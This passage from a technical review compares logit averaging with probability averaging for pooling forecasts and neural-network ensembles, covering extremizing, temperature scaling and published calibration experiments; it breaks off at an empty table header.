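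The logit average's extra confidence lowers the expected log loss only if the event's true probability is above about 0.87. The logit average has a log loss of 0.08 if the event happens and 2.58 if it doesn't, compared with 0.23 and 1.58 for the probability average.

With two equally weighted members and two possible answers, the logit average is never the less confident of the two averages. Let p₁ and p₂ be the members' probabilities for the answer that the probability average ranks first, so p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, and let qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. The probability average gives this answer odds of (p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂), and the logit average gives it odds of √(p₁p₂/(q₁q₂)). Squaring both and cross-multiplying, the second is at least as large as the first if

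p₁p₂(q₁ + q₂)² − q₁q₂(p₁ + p₂)² ≥ 0

The left-hand side simplifies to (p₁ + p₂ − 1)(p₁ − p₂)², and neither factor can be negative. The two averages give equal confidence only when the members agree exactly or when p₁ + p₂ = 1. In the second case, both averages are 0.5.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that the two averages also rank the same answer first in this setting, and shows that adding the logits gives that answer too. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the rules here, so comparing them requires log loss, calibration or decisions at a threshold other than 0.5.

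The result fails with three members. Suppose their logits for "yes" are 4, −2 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.982, 0.119 and 0.119. The probabilities average to 0.407, which gives "no" with a confidence of 0.593. The logits average to zero, which gives a confidence of exactly 0.5, the lowest possible with two answers. If the first logit were 4.3, averaging logits would give "yes" with a confidence of 0.525, while averaging probabilities would still give "no". Two members with logits of 4 and −2 and weights of one third and two thirds produce the same averages as the first example, so the proof also requires equal weights.

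With three possible answers, the result can fail even for two equally weighted members. If one network gives the three animals probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, the probability average has a confidence of 0.495 and the logit average only 0.413. Classifiers usually choose among many answers and ensembles often have more than two members, so how the two averages compare in practice must be measured.

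### The veto effect

The geometric mean multiplies probabilities, so a member that gives an answer almost no probability can rule it out for the whole group. Razafindralambo and colleagues compare averaging logits to a logical "and". They compare averaging probabilities to an "or", since an answer keeps some probability if any member supports it.

The veto can be useful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and assigns the beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under the second, sees nothing and assigns 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Averaging the probabilities leaves the third bed at 49.98%, although between them the experts have almost ruled out the other two. Averaging the logits gives it 94.6%, so with three or more answers, a logit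 average can be far more confident than any of its members.

When logits are averaged, one confidently wrong model can greatly increase the ensemble's log loss. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of one in a million and another gives it 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.25, while averaging the logits gives a probability of about 0.001. If the event happens, the log loss is 1.39 for the probability average and 6.91 for the logit average. The log loss of an equally weighted average of k probabilities is never more than ln k above the best member's, but a logit average has no such limit. Adding members reduces the wrong model's influence without removing it. If nine models give 0.5 and one gives one in a million, the logit average gives 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the probability average. If one member gives the event a probability of exactly zero, the logit average also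 gives zero, however many members support the event.

### Averaging or adding

In the two-signal example, averaging logits does no better than averaging probabilities. When both forecasters give 0.80, both averages are 0.80, but the correct probability is 0.941.

Adding the logits gives the correct answer. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of ln 4. Two such logits add up to ln 16, which means odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.941. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. The event in the example happens half the time, so the odds beforehand are 1 and each forecaster's logit is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that forecaster's signal. If the signals are independent given the outcome, the likelihood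 ratio for both together is the product of the two ratios, so the logits add.

If both forecasters see the same signal, 0.80 is correct, but adding their logits still gives 0.941, because it counts one piece of evidence twice. The expected log losses show what each mistake costs:

| | Logits averaged | Logits added |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent signals | 0.429 | 0.374 |
| One signal seen by both | 0.500 | 0.615 |

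Averaging when the signals are independent costs 0.055. Adding when the forecasters share a signal costs about twice as much, 0.115.

### How much to sharpen

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the choice between averaging and adding logits with a coin drawn from a basket of one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the coin land heads once and put the probability that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it should be 4/5, the result of adding their logits.

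Adding forecasters' logits can be wrong even when their evidence is separate. In Neyman's version, the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the forecasters predict tomorrow's flip. After seeing one head each, both say 2/3. If they saw different flips, the correct combination is 3/4, but adding gives 4/5. Both flips are evidence about the coin's chance of heads, so they remain correlated even given tomorrow's result.

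A formula in Neyman's thesis covers the cases in between. The event is as likely to happen as not, and the members' signals follow a joint normal distribution, centred on one set of values if the event happens and on the opposite values if it doesn't. The best combination is then a weighted sum of logits. For k equally good members whose signals all have the same correlation ρ with one another, given the outcome, it simplifies to

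combined logit = γ × (mean logit), with γ = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The factor γ is 1 when the members all see the same signal, which is averaging, and k when their signals are independent, which is adding. If every member gives 0.8, the correct combined forecasts are:

| Correlation ρ | γ, two members | Forecast | γ, ten members | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.941 | 10 | 0.999999 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.864 | 1.82 | 0.926 |
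| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.811 | 1.10 | 0.821 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.800 |

If the correlation ρ is above zero, γ can't exceed 1/ρ, however many members join. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reached the same general conclusion with a different model, finding that the best combination moves smoothly from averaging towards strong sharpening as the forecasters' information overlaps less. According to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), the forecasts people combine usually come from overlapping information and similar methods. Adding the logits of such forecasts would make the result overconfident.

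Sometimes no single factor can correct the mean logit. Tammet and colleagues simulated two forecasters who share one signal that is right 80% of the time and each have a private signal that is right 75% of the time. Suppose the shared signal points to "yes" and both private signals point to "no". Each forecaster weighs odds of 4 to 1 for "yes" against 3 to 1 for "no" and reports a probability of 0.571 for "yes". All three signals together give odds of 4 to 9 for "yes", or a probability of 0.308. Both forecasters lean towards "yes" when the combined evidence favours "no", and multiplying their mean logit by a positive number can't change its sign. The best factor in this simulation was 1.2, which left an excess log loss of 0.044 bits per forecast (one bit is 0.693 in the natural-logarithm units used elsewhere).

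They also measured the excess log loss, in bits per forecast, of three rules in settings where the correct probability was known:

| How the two forecasts arose | Probabilities averaged | Logits averaged | Logits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts from independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Forecasts for two readings of an ambiguous question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, with each logit doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

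In the second setting, a question mentions "Cambridge", and one forecast is for the city in England and the other for the one in Massachusetts. Only one reading applies and each is equally likely, so the average of the two probabilities is exactly right. In the third setting, the forecasters are overconfident, and their logits are twice what they should be. Averaging the two logits therefore gives the sum of the correct ones, which is the right answer. This is why the overconfident forecasters in the previous section had a well-calibrated average, since they gave 0.94 instead of 0.80, and 0.94 has about twice the logit of 0.80.

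### Extremizing

Multiplying the mean logit by a factor above 1 is a form of extremizing. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, define extremizing as a move away from the base rate, not simply towards 0 or 1. If it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 0.30 is evidence for rain, so extremizing should raise it, even though 0.30 is closer to 0 than to 1.

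The general formula therefore measures each logit from that of the base rate π:

combined logit = logit(π) + γ × (mean logit − logit(π))

With γ = k, this formula adds the members' evidence but counts the base rate only once. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both give a 0.30 probability of rain where the base rate is 0.20. Adding their logits gives 0.155, which is below the base rate even though both had evidence for rain. The corrected formula gives 0.42. In a simulation by Tammet and colleagues with a base rate of 0.3, counting the base rate twice increased the loss by 0.056 bits per forecast.

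Satopää and Ungar use variance to explain why extremizing is needed. Calibrated forecasts vary more when the forecaster has more information, because they move further from the base rate. The best combination of calibrated forecasts must therefore vary at least as much as its most variable member. They proved that a weighted average never varies more than that member, and that it matches the best combination only if one member already has all the information the others provide. In the two-signal example, each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.090, while the average has a variance of 0.061 and the correct combination has a variance of 0.132. The same argument applies to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, which have no 0 or 1 to move towards.

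When the base rate is one half, extremizing by γ is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/γ, so one can fit γ on held-out data without knowing how much information the members share. The fitted value also reflects the members' own miscalibration. Independent evidence raises γ and overconfidence in the members lowers it, so a fitted γ near 1 may mean that the two effects have cancelled. Tammet and colleagues cite Baron and colleagues (2014) among studies in which γ above 1 improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

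### Pooling calibrated experts

Neyman and Roughgarden argue that logit averaging suits calibrated experts because it gives more weight to confident forecasts than probability averaging does. If one expert gives an event 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the logit average is about 3% and the probability average about 25%. When a calibrated expert says 0.1%, the event happens once in a thousand cases, so that forecast is strong evidence, while the 50% forecast is no evidence either way. With logit averaging, it also doesn't matter whether experts update on shared evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. If they all learn the same fact and update correctly, their logits all move by the same amount, and so does the average.

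An obvious objection to averaging logits is that extreme forecasts can heavily influence the result even when they are wrong. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which a system learns two experts' weights over T rounds. In the first round, Expert 1, who has at least half the weight, gives a probability of e^(−T) to the event that occurs, while Expert 2 gives it 1/2. The pool's log loss in that round is then at least about T/2, and the pool can't make up this loss even if Expert 2 is perfect from then on. No method of learning the weights can guarantee good results when experts may make forecasts like these.

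If the experts are calibrated, the expected total log loss of Neyman and Roughgarden's algorithm over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most a constant times √T log T, so the excess per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee still holds under imperfect calibration as long as no expert understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. Neyman and Roughgarden cite studies in which modern networks trained on log loss were well calibrated. However, Guo and colleagues found large overconfidence in the networks they tested, and good average calibration wouldn't ensure that the smallest probabilities are accurate. It is worth checking those probabilities in particular before relying on the argument.

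Calibrated members also don't guarantee a calibrated result. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's condition for preserving calibration applies to any combination rule, and logit averaging is miscalibrated in their example too. The event never happens when both forecasters give 0.25, but the logit average is still 0.25. Adding the logits gives 0.10, which is also too high, so forecasts may need more sharpening than adding provides.

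Even the direction of the error isn't fixed. Satopää and colleagues describe averages of log-odds as underconfident when the members are calibrated, citing Ranjan and Gneiting, but the Ranjan and Gneiting theorem concerns averages of probabilities. Tammet and colleagues did find underconfident logit averages when calibrated forecasters had independent evidence. But consider two calibrated forecasters who always favour the same one of two answers. The logit average favours it too, so its accuracy equals theirs, which equals their mean confidence. By the two-member result above, the logit average is more confident than that whenever their forecasts differ, so it is overconfident overall. This constructed example has such a pair:

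| The two forecasts | Share of cases | Logit average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 25% | 0.990 | 99% |
| 0.99 and 0.60, in either order | 50% | 0.924 | 99% |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 25% | 0.600 | 21% |

Each forecaster is calibrated, and the event happens in 79.5% of cases. The average of their probabilities has a mean of 0.795, while the logit average has a mean of 0.860. Logit averages of calibrated models may therefore need softening in some cases and sharpening in others.

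## Experiments on ensembles that average probabilities

Deep ensembles have long had a reputation for good calibration. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that deep ensembles gave well-calibrated probabilities, and in 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found them less overconfident than rival methods on data unlike the training set. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, cite both results as reasons people prefer ensembles where safety matters. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes deep ensembles as often well calibrated across a wide range of tasks.

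The single networks in the early studies were overconfident, and Rahaman and Thiery argue that this made averaging seem to improve calibration in general. The theorems on averaging predict that it worsens calibration when the single networks are already calibrated, so Rahaman and Thiery tested both overconfident and calibrated networks.

### The same networks with and without calibration

Rahaman and Thiery trained several networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. They averaged the networks' unscaled probabilities, then temperature-scaled each network separately and averaged again.

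| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average of uncalibrated networks, then calibrated | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Averaging the overconfident networks lowered ECE by about 4 percentage points, while averaging the calibrated ones raised it by about 11. Calibrating the networks before averaging also gave the ensemble a worse log loss than averaging them uncalibrated.

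The Wu and Gales bound accounts for a good part of the ensemble's 13.2% ECE. A model's mean confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the calibrated networks had a mean confidence of at most 72.9%. The ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed that either, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so its ECE must be at least 5.5%. The bound doesn't include the confidence lost when networks rank different answers first. If the ensemble was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 65.2%, between 3.5 and 7.7 points below that of its members.

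Averaging seems to have lowered confidence too far on some predictions, even when the individual networks were overconfident. Those networks had a mean confidence of at most 80.6%, so their average could be overconfident by at most 2.2 points overall, and its ECE of 5.9% must include some underconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery also report that the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1 in all their experiments, so every ensemble needed sharpening.

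Newer experiments show that the old belief often holds in ordinary practice. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles of four or eight networks on four tasks. They varied the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits overfitting. Their ECE figures for single networks and for the ensembles were:

| Task | Single, tuned weight decay | Ensemble | Single, no weight decay | Ensemble |
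|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.2% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Chemical compounds | 4.2% | 3.4% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Forest cover | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| News articles | 4.5% | 2.0% | 10.3% | 2.9% |

Averaging improved calibration in all eight comparisons. With tuned weight decay, averaging raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.4 points, compared with 7.6 points on CIFAR-100, so the bound forced much less underconfidence here.

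### Calibrating before or after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery compared four procedures:

- A: average the probabilities and leave them as they are.
- B: calibrate each network with its own temperature, then average.
- C: apply one shared temperature to every network before averaging, chosen to give the average the lowest log loss.
- D: average first, then fit a temperature to the result.

Procedure D has no logits, so it raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

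The two-signal forecasters show why the order of calibration and averaging matters. Each forecaster is already calibrated, so B changes nothing. When the forecasters agree, A and B both give 0.80, but the correct probability is 0.941. The fitted temperature is T = 1/2 for both C and D. C raises each forecaster's 0.80 to 0.941 before averaging, while D averages first and then raises the 0.80 to 0.941. C therefore makes each forecaster overconfident so that their average is calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern in real networks, where the shared temperature left the members slightly overconfident and their average nearly calibrated.

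They tested the procedures on ensembles of 30 networks with very little training data. The networks also used mixup, a form of data augmentation that trains on blends of two images and blends the labels in the same proportions. A blend that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The ECE figures were:

| Data set (images available) | Single network | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
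| CIFAR-100 (5,000) | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Retinal photographs (5,000) | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette photographs (1,000) | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| Handwritten digits (500) | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% |

Plain averaging improved accuracy and log loss on all five data sets but worsened ECE on all of them. Calibrating after averaging kept the gain in accuracy and lowered log loss further. Procedure B generally did worse than C and D, which performed about equally well. Replacing the mean with a median, or dropping outlying predictions before averaging, did not consistently improve results.

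The practical difference between C and D is that C can change the ensemble's answer, because it alters the members' probabilities before they are combined, while D never does. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared the two in a single run per task and found nearly identical log loss and ECE. In their main experiments, separate temperatures improved the calibration of the individual CIFAR-10 networks but worsened that of the ensemble. A shared temperature improved the ensemble's ECE on three of the four tasks but sometimes worsened it for chemical compounds, so it's worth checking the result on fresh data.

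Wu and Gales ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 with four network designs and 5,000 held-out images. They chose temperatures to minimise ECE, not log loss.

| Design | Accuracy | No calibration | Temperatures before averaging | One temperature after | Six temperatures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-100 | 81% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
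| DenseNet-121 | 83% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 83% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Scaling before averaging did far less harm here than in Rahaman and Thiery's test, probably because the temperatures were tuned for the ensemble, as in C. The main text doesn't say whether they minimise the ECE of the ensemble or of each member. When Wu and Gales calibrated each member individually, all three ensemble designs they plotted were underconfident.

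Temperature scaling has the weakness that it moves every prediction in the same direction. To address this, Wu and Gales divided the predictions into six ranges of ensemble confidence and gave each range its own temperature. The last column shows the results. ECE fell for DenseNet-100 and Wide ResNet, with no clear difference for the other two designs.

They also combined the four designs, each a calibrated ensemble of ten networks, using weights chosen to minimize log loss. The combination was slightly underconfident, with an ECE of 2.2%, which fell to 1.2% after recalibration. Averaging calibrated ensembles therefore doesn't preserve their calibration. The underconfidence was small here because accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%.

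### How much held-out data calibration needs

Calibrating with a temperature fitted on too few examples can be worse than not calibrating at all. Fredsgaard and Schmidt held out different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set to fit the temperature. Without scaling, their ensembles had a log loss of about 0.13. With a shared temperature, the mean log loss over ten runs was 0.54 when they fitted it on 50 images and 1.05 when they used 100. With 250 or more images, scaling no longer made the log loss worse.

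The huge standard errors suggest that one or two runs went badly wrong. We would expect this from the failure Mattei and Loureiro described, in which a held-out set without errors pushes every confidence towards 100%. An ensemble that is wrong on 4.1% of images has about a one-in-eight chance of making no errors on 50 of them.

Rahaman and Thiery also fitted temperatures on 50 images, but their CIFAR-10 ensemble was wrong about 30% of the time, so there were plenty of errors to fit the temperature to. Even so, ECE after calibration had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across different sets of 50. A more accurate ensemble needs a larger held-out set because it makes fewer errors. But holding out more images leaves fewer for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt usually got the best results by holding out 1% to 5%.

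### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

If overconfident members can make a well-calibrated ensemble, training each member to be as good as possible on its own may not produce the best ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this by choosing the settings that minimized the whole ensemble's log loss instead of a single network's.

Results for weight decay were mixed. The best penalty for the ensemble was weaker on three tasks and the same for news articles. The weaker penalty lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.9% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10. On forest cover, it raised ECE from 0.1% to 0.4% but lowered the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16%. For chemical compounds, the error rate fell from 19.2% to 18.5% and ECE stayed at 3.4%. These gains are modest, given that the search has to train a full ensemble at every setting.

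Early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving, gave a clearer result. Joint early stopping, which monitors the ensemble's log loss instead of each member's, made training run longer, and the ensembles ended with lower error and log loss. Their ECE improved on three tasks and held steady for chemical compounds, while the individual networks generally became worse calibrated. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit, presumably because the extra training had already made the members overconfident enough to offset the averaging.

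### More members, dropout and SWAG

Most of the underconfidence appears when the first few members are added to the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery measured this on CIFAR-10, apparently in the same setting of 1,000 images and mixup, since the figures match.

| Networks averaged | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 7.3% | 12.4% | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| Brier score, summed over classes | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.435 | 0.432 |
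| ECE after calibrating the average | – | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

The binary identity suggests that the effect is proportional to 1 − 1/k. A rise that follows this formula and levels off 7 points above the single network would give 12.6%, 13.4% and 13.8%, very close to the measured values. The identity concerns a different score, so the match is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the explanation that disagreement among members causes the extra miscalibration. After the average is calibrated, ensemble size makes little difference to ECE.

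The effect isn't limited to separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of one network at prediction time and averages many such runs. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training, then averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. Rahaman and Thiery compared twenty individual models with their average, using mixup and the full training sets:

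| Method and data set | Individual models, ECE | Average, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG, CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| SWAG, CIFAR-100 | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 9.1% |

### Data augmentation

Mixup and ensembling each reduce overconfidence, so using both can make a model underconfident. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-10 experiments with 1,000 images, mixup cut a single network's ECE from 20.7% to 7.0%. Averaging the predictions of 30 such networks raised it to 13.9%.

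Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found the same conflict with full training sets. They applied mixup to deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup made all three kinds of ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated. In the CIFAR-100 case they examined closely, the networks without mixup were overconfident, the single network with mixup was underconfident, and the ensemble with mixup was even more underconfident.

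They blame the soft labels. Training on targets such as "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog" lowers a network's confidence even on clear images. This helps a single network, which has no other check on its overconfidence, but averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence wherever its members disagree. They tested this explanation with label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of every label to the other classes. It also worsened the ensembles' ECE, most of all when it moved 20% or more. AugMix, which distorts images but keeps their labels intact, combined well with ensembles.

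As a remedy, they propose CAMixup, which applies mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy for every class on held-out images to decide which classes get mixup in the next pass. In one CIFAR-10 run, cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Compared with ordinary mixup, CAMixup cut BatchEnsemble's ECE by a factor of more than five and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

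On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the conflict was slight. Mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and CAMixup lowered it to 1.5%. The size of the conflict evidently depends on the data and the network.

Augmentation can also help an ensemble's calibration. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, gave each member a different augmentation and mixed in some unaltered images. They report better accuracy and calibration on both ordinary and shifted data. Their augmentations relied on distorting the images, so the result doesn't contradict the explanation based on soft labels.

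### Forecasting El Niño

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, encountered the same problem outside image benchmarks, in the applied task of forecasting El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather worldwide. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations. Each network used three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds to predict which of four phases, from La Niña to El Niño, would hold in each of the next 24 months.

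The networks were well calibrated without adjustment. On average over all 24 months, each ensemble had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score than every member. But its ECE was worse than that of almost all its members because its probabilities were too low, mostly in forecasts for the next few months. In those forecasts, the ensemble was more accurate than its best member but had a worse log loss and Brier score.

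McAfee and Barnes repeated the experiment with ten networks for each of four forecast horizons. These ensembles beat all their members on every score at every horizon but were still underconfident. The poor short-range scores therefore came partly from training one network for all 24 months. In the main experiment, fitting a separate temperature for each forecast month brought the ensembles' ECE within the range of their members' and removed the short-range deficit in log loss and Brier score.

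The ensembles were still well calibrated in absolute terms, and accuracy stopped improving after about 10 to 20 members. But skipping recalibration because of deep ensembles' reputation would have made short-range forecasts worse.

### When the data change

Networks tend to become more overconfident as inputs move away from their training data, so an ensemble's lower confidence should be more useful there. Rahaman and Thiery saw this growing overconfidence within the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. They ranked test images by distance from the nearest training image, measured in a separate network's representation. Average entropy rose with distance, as it should, but accuracy fell faster than confidence.

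Wen and colleagues found the expected benefit on corrupted photographs, which add noise, blur and similar damage to the test images. They trained BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100 with AugMix, with and without mixup:

| Training | ECE, clean images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| AugMix and mixup | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Mixup made the ensemble underconfident on clean images, and the lower confidence improved its calibration on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10, however, adding mixup to AugMix raised ECE on corrupted images from 2.6% to 2.8%.

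Rahaman and Thiery got the opposite result with noisy CIFAR-10 images. Their single networks had an ECE of 6.6%, the ensemble had 15.1%, and calibrating the average reduced this to 1.7%. These networks had trained on 1,000 images with mixup, and the ensemble was already badly underconfident on clean images. The noise lowered the single networks' accuracy only from about 66% to 59%, which was probably too little to offset this underconfidence. So whether an ensemble's lower confidence helps under a shift depends on how underconfident it already is before the shift and how far accuracy falls.

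This makes recalibration risky when the model may meet data unlike the held-out data used to set the temperature. An underconfident ensemble gets a temperature below 1, which sharpens every later prediction, including those on unfamiliar inputs. The sharpening helped on Rahaman and Thiery's noisy images, but Wen and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved calibration on clean test data and not on shifted data. They cite the same finding from Ovadia and colleagues.

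Disagreement among members may signal falling accuracy when their average confidence doesn't. McAfee and Barnes tested their networks on simulated climates up to 2098. Performance began to fall in the first half of the century, and from about 2040 the members disagreed more at all forecast horizons. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' mean entropy fell slightly, so single networks became slightly more confident on average as they became less accurate. The ensemble's lead over its average member grew with the disagreement. But disagreement was a poor guide to the size of the errors. It rose most for the shortest forecasts, while log loss worsened relatively more at five to ten months.

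Abe and colleagues are more sceptical about disagreement. The members of their image ensembles also disagreed more on shifted data. But disagreement was almost the same on ordinary and shifted images when single networks were equally uncertain about them. The extra disagreement thus reflected uncertainty already present in single networks' predictions. McAfee and Barnes didn't make this comparison, and in their long-range forecasts disagreement tended to be higher when the individual members were more certain, so the two results don't strictly conflict. In the climate simulations, the members' entropy alone would still not have revealed the deterioration at long range.

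### One larger network instead

An ensemble of four networks takes about as much computation to run as one network four times the size. Abe and colleagues tested whether the larger network would give the same benefits by comparing an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble and the wider network both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the ordinary test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. They also outperformed a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

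Abe and colleagues then looked for an advantage of ensembles specific to shifted data. Across many single networks, performance on ordinary test images predicts performance on shifted ones, so a method with special robustness should do better on shifted images than its ordinary score predicts. The ensembles did no better than predicted on accuracy, log loss, Brier score or a squared version of calibration error. Mixing different network designs in one ensemble didn't help, nor did dropout or two other methods that imitate an ensemble within one network.

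Ensembling improves on a single member, but the experiments challenge the idea that several diverse predictions provide something a better single network can't. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, because training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. The El Niño ensembles beat all their members, but those members were all the same size, so the result isn't evidence that a larger single network couldn't do as well.

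### Where ECE misleads

Almost any single El Niño network would look better than the ensemble if judged by ECE alone, but the ensemble had the better log loss and Brier score overall. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment with 5,000 images, averaging more than tripled ECE while lowering log loss from 2.18 to 1.91. A low ECE on familiar data is also weak evidence of a low ECE on new data. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between a network's ECE on ordinary images and its ECE on shifted ones, so they used the squared version, which was correlated across the two.

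Choosing a temperature to minimise ECE can make the probabilities worse by other measures. When Wu and Gales did this for the averaged DenseNet-100 predictions, ECE fell from 2.5% to 1.8% but log loss rose from 0.670 to 0.685. They also computed a kernel calibration error, which compares predictions with outcomes without sorting them into bins. Calibrating the averaged predictions raised this error for three of the four designs and left it about the same for DenseNet-121. By this measure, LeNet was the best calibrated of the four, although it had by far the worst ECE before calibration.

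ECE also depends on the bins and the sample, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, like many in the tables above, are weak evidence. The jump from 2.1% to 13.2% is too large to result from the choice of bins, because the gap between accuracy and mean confidence alone guarantees at least 5.5 points of it with any bins.

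## Experiments that compare logit averaging with probability averaging

When an ensemble's members are similar networks trained on the same data, averaging their logits usually gives about the same accuracy as averaging their probabilities. *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data* (Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham, 2023) compared the two rules and found no significant difference in accuracy or in a rank-based measure of calibration on data with balanced classes. On long-tailed data, where a few classes supply most of the examples, logit averaging did better if the networks had trained with a loss function that corrects for the imbalance.

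Razafindralambo and colleagues tested their power means on ensembles of ten networks and looked for the order r with the lowest log loss (0 averages logits and 1 averages probabilities):

| Task | Classes | Best r |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 0.6 to 1 |

Both rules beat the individual networks on all three tasks, but neither was always better than the other. Probability averaging looked less favourable on the skin lesions, about two thirds of which are harmless moles. This fits the result on long-tailed data.

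The film-review networks were small transformers with two possible answers. A language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very improbable. When logits are averaged, one member that gives a token a very low probability can sharply lower the ensemble's probability for that token. This effect could matter more in language models, so these results may not carry over to them.

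### Higher confidence in right and wrong answers

The proofs don't show which average is more confident when there are more than two members or more than two answers. In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022) measured this on three datasets with three network designs. They tested deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a combination that applies dropout to every member of an ensemble.

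Averaging logits instead of probabilities cut ECE from 12.03% to 5.44% for dropout on CIFAR-10, but it raised mean confidence in wrong answers from 51.31% to 94.58% for the mixture on noisy images of handwritten digits. Averaging logits raised confidence in both cases. This brought the dropout model's confidence closer to its accuracy because the model was underconfident on ordinary test images, but it made the error worse on the noisy images, where the answers were wrong.

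The first author's thesis, Njieutcheu Tassi (2024), in *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, repeats the comparison on four datasets and adds a fourth method, which averages the members' internal features in pairs. Some of the results were:

| Data and method | Accuracy | Confidence, probabilities averaged | Confidence, logits averaged | ECE, probabilities averaged | ECE, logits averaged |
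|---|---|---|---|---|---|
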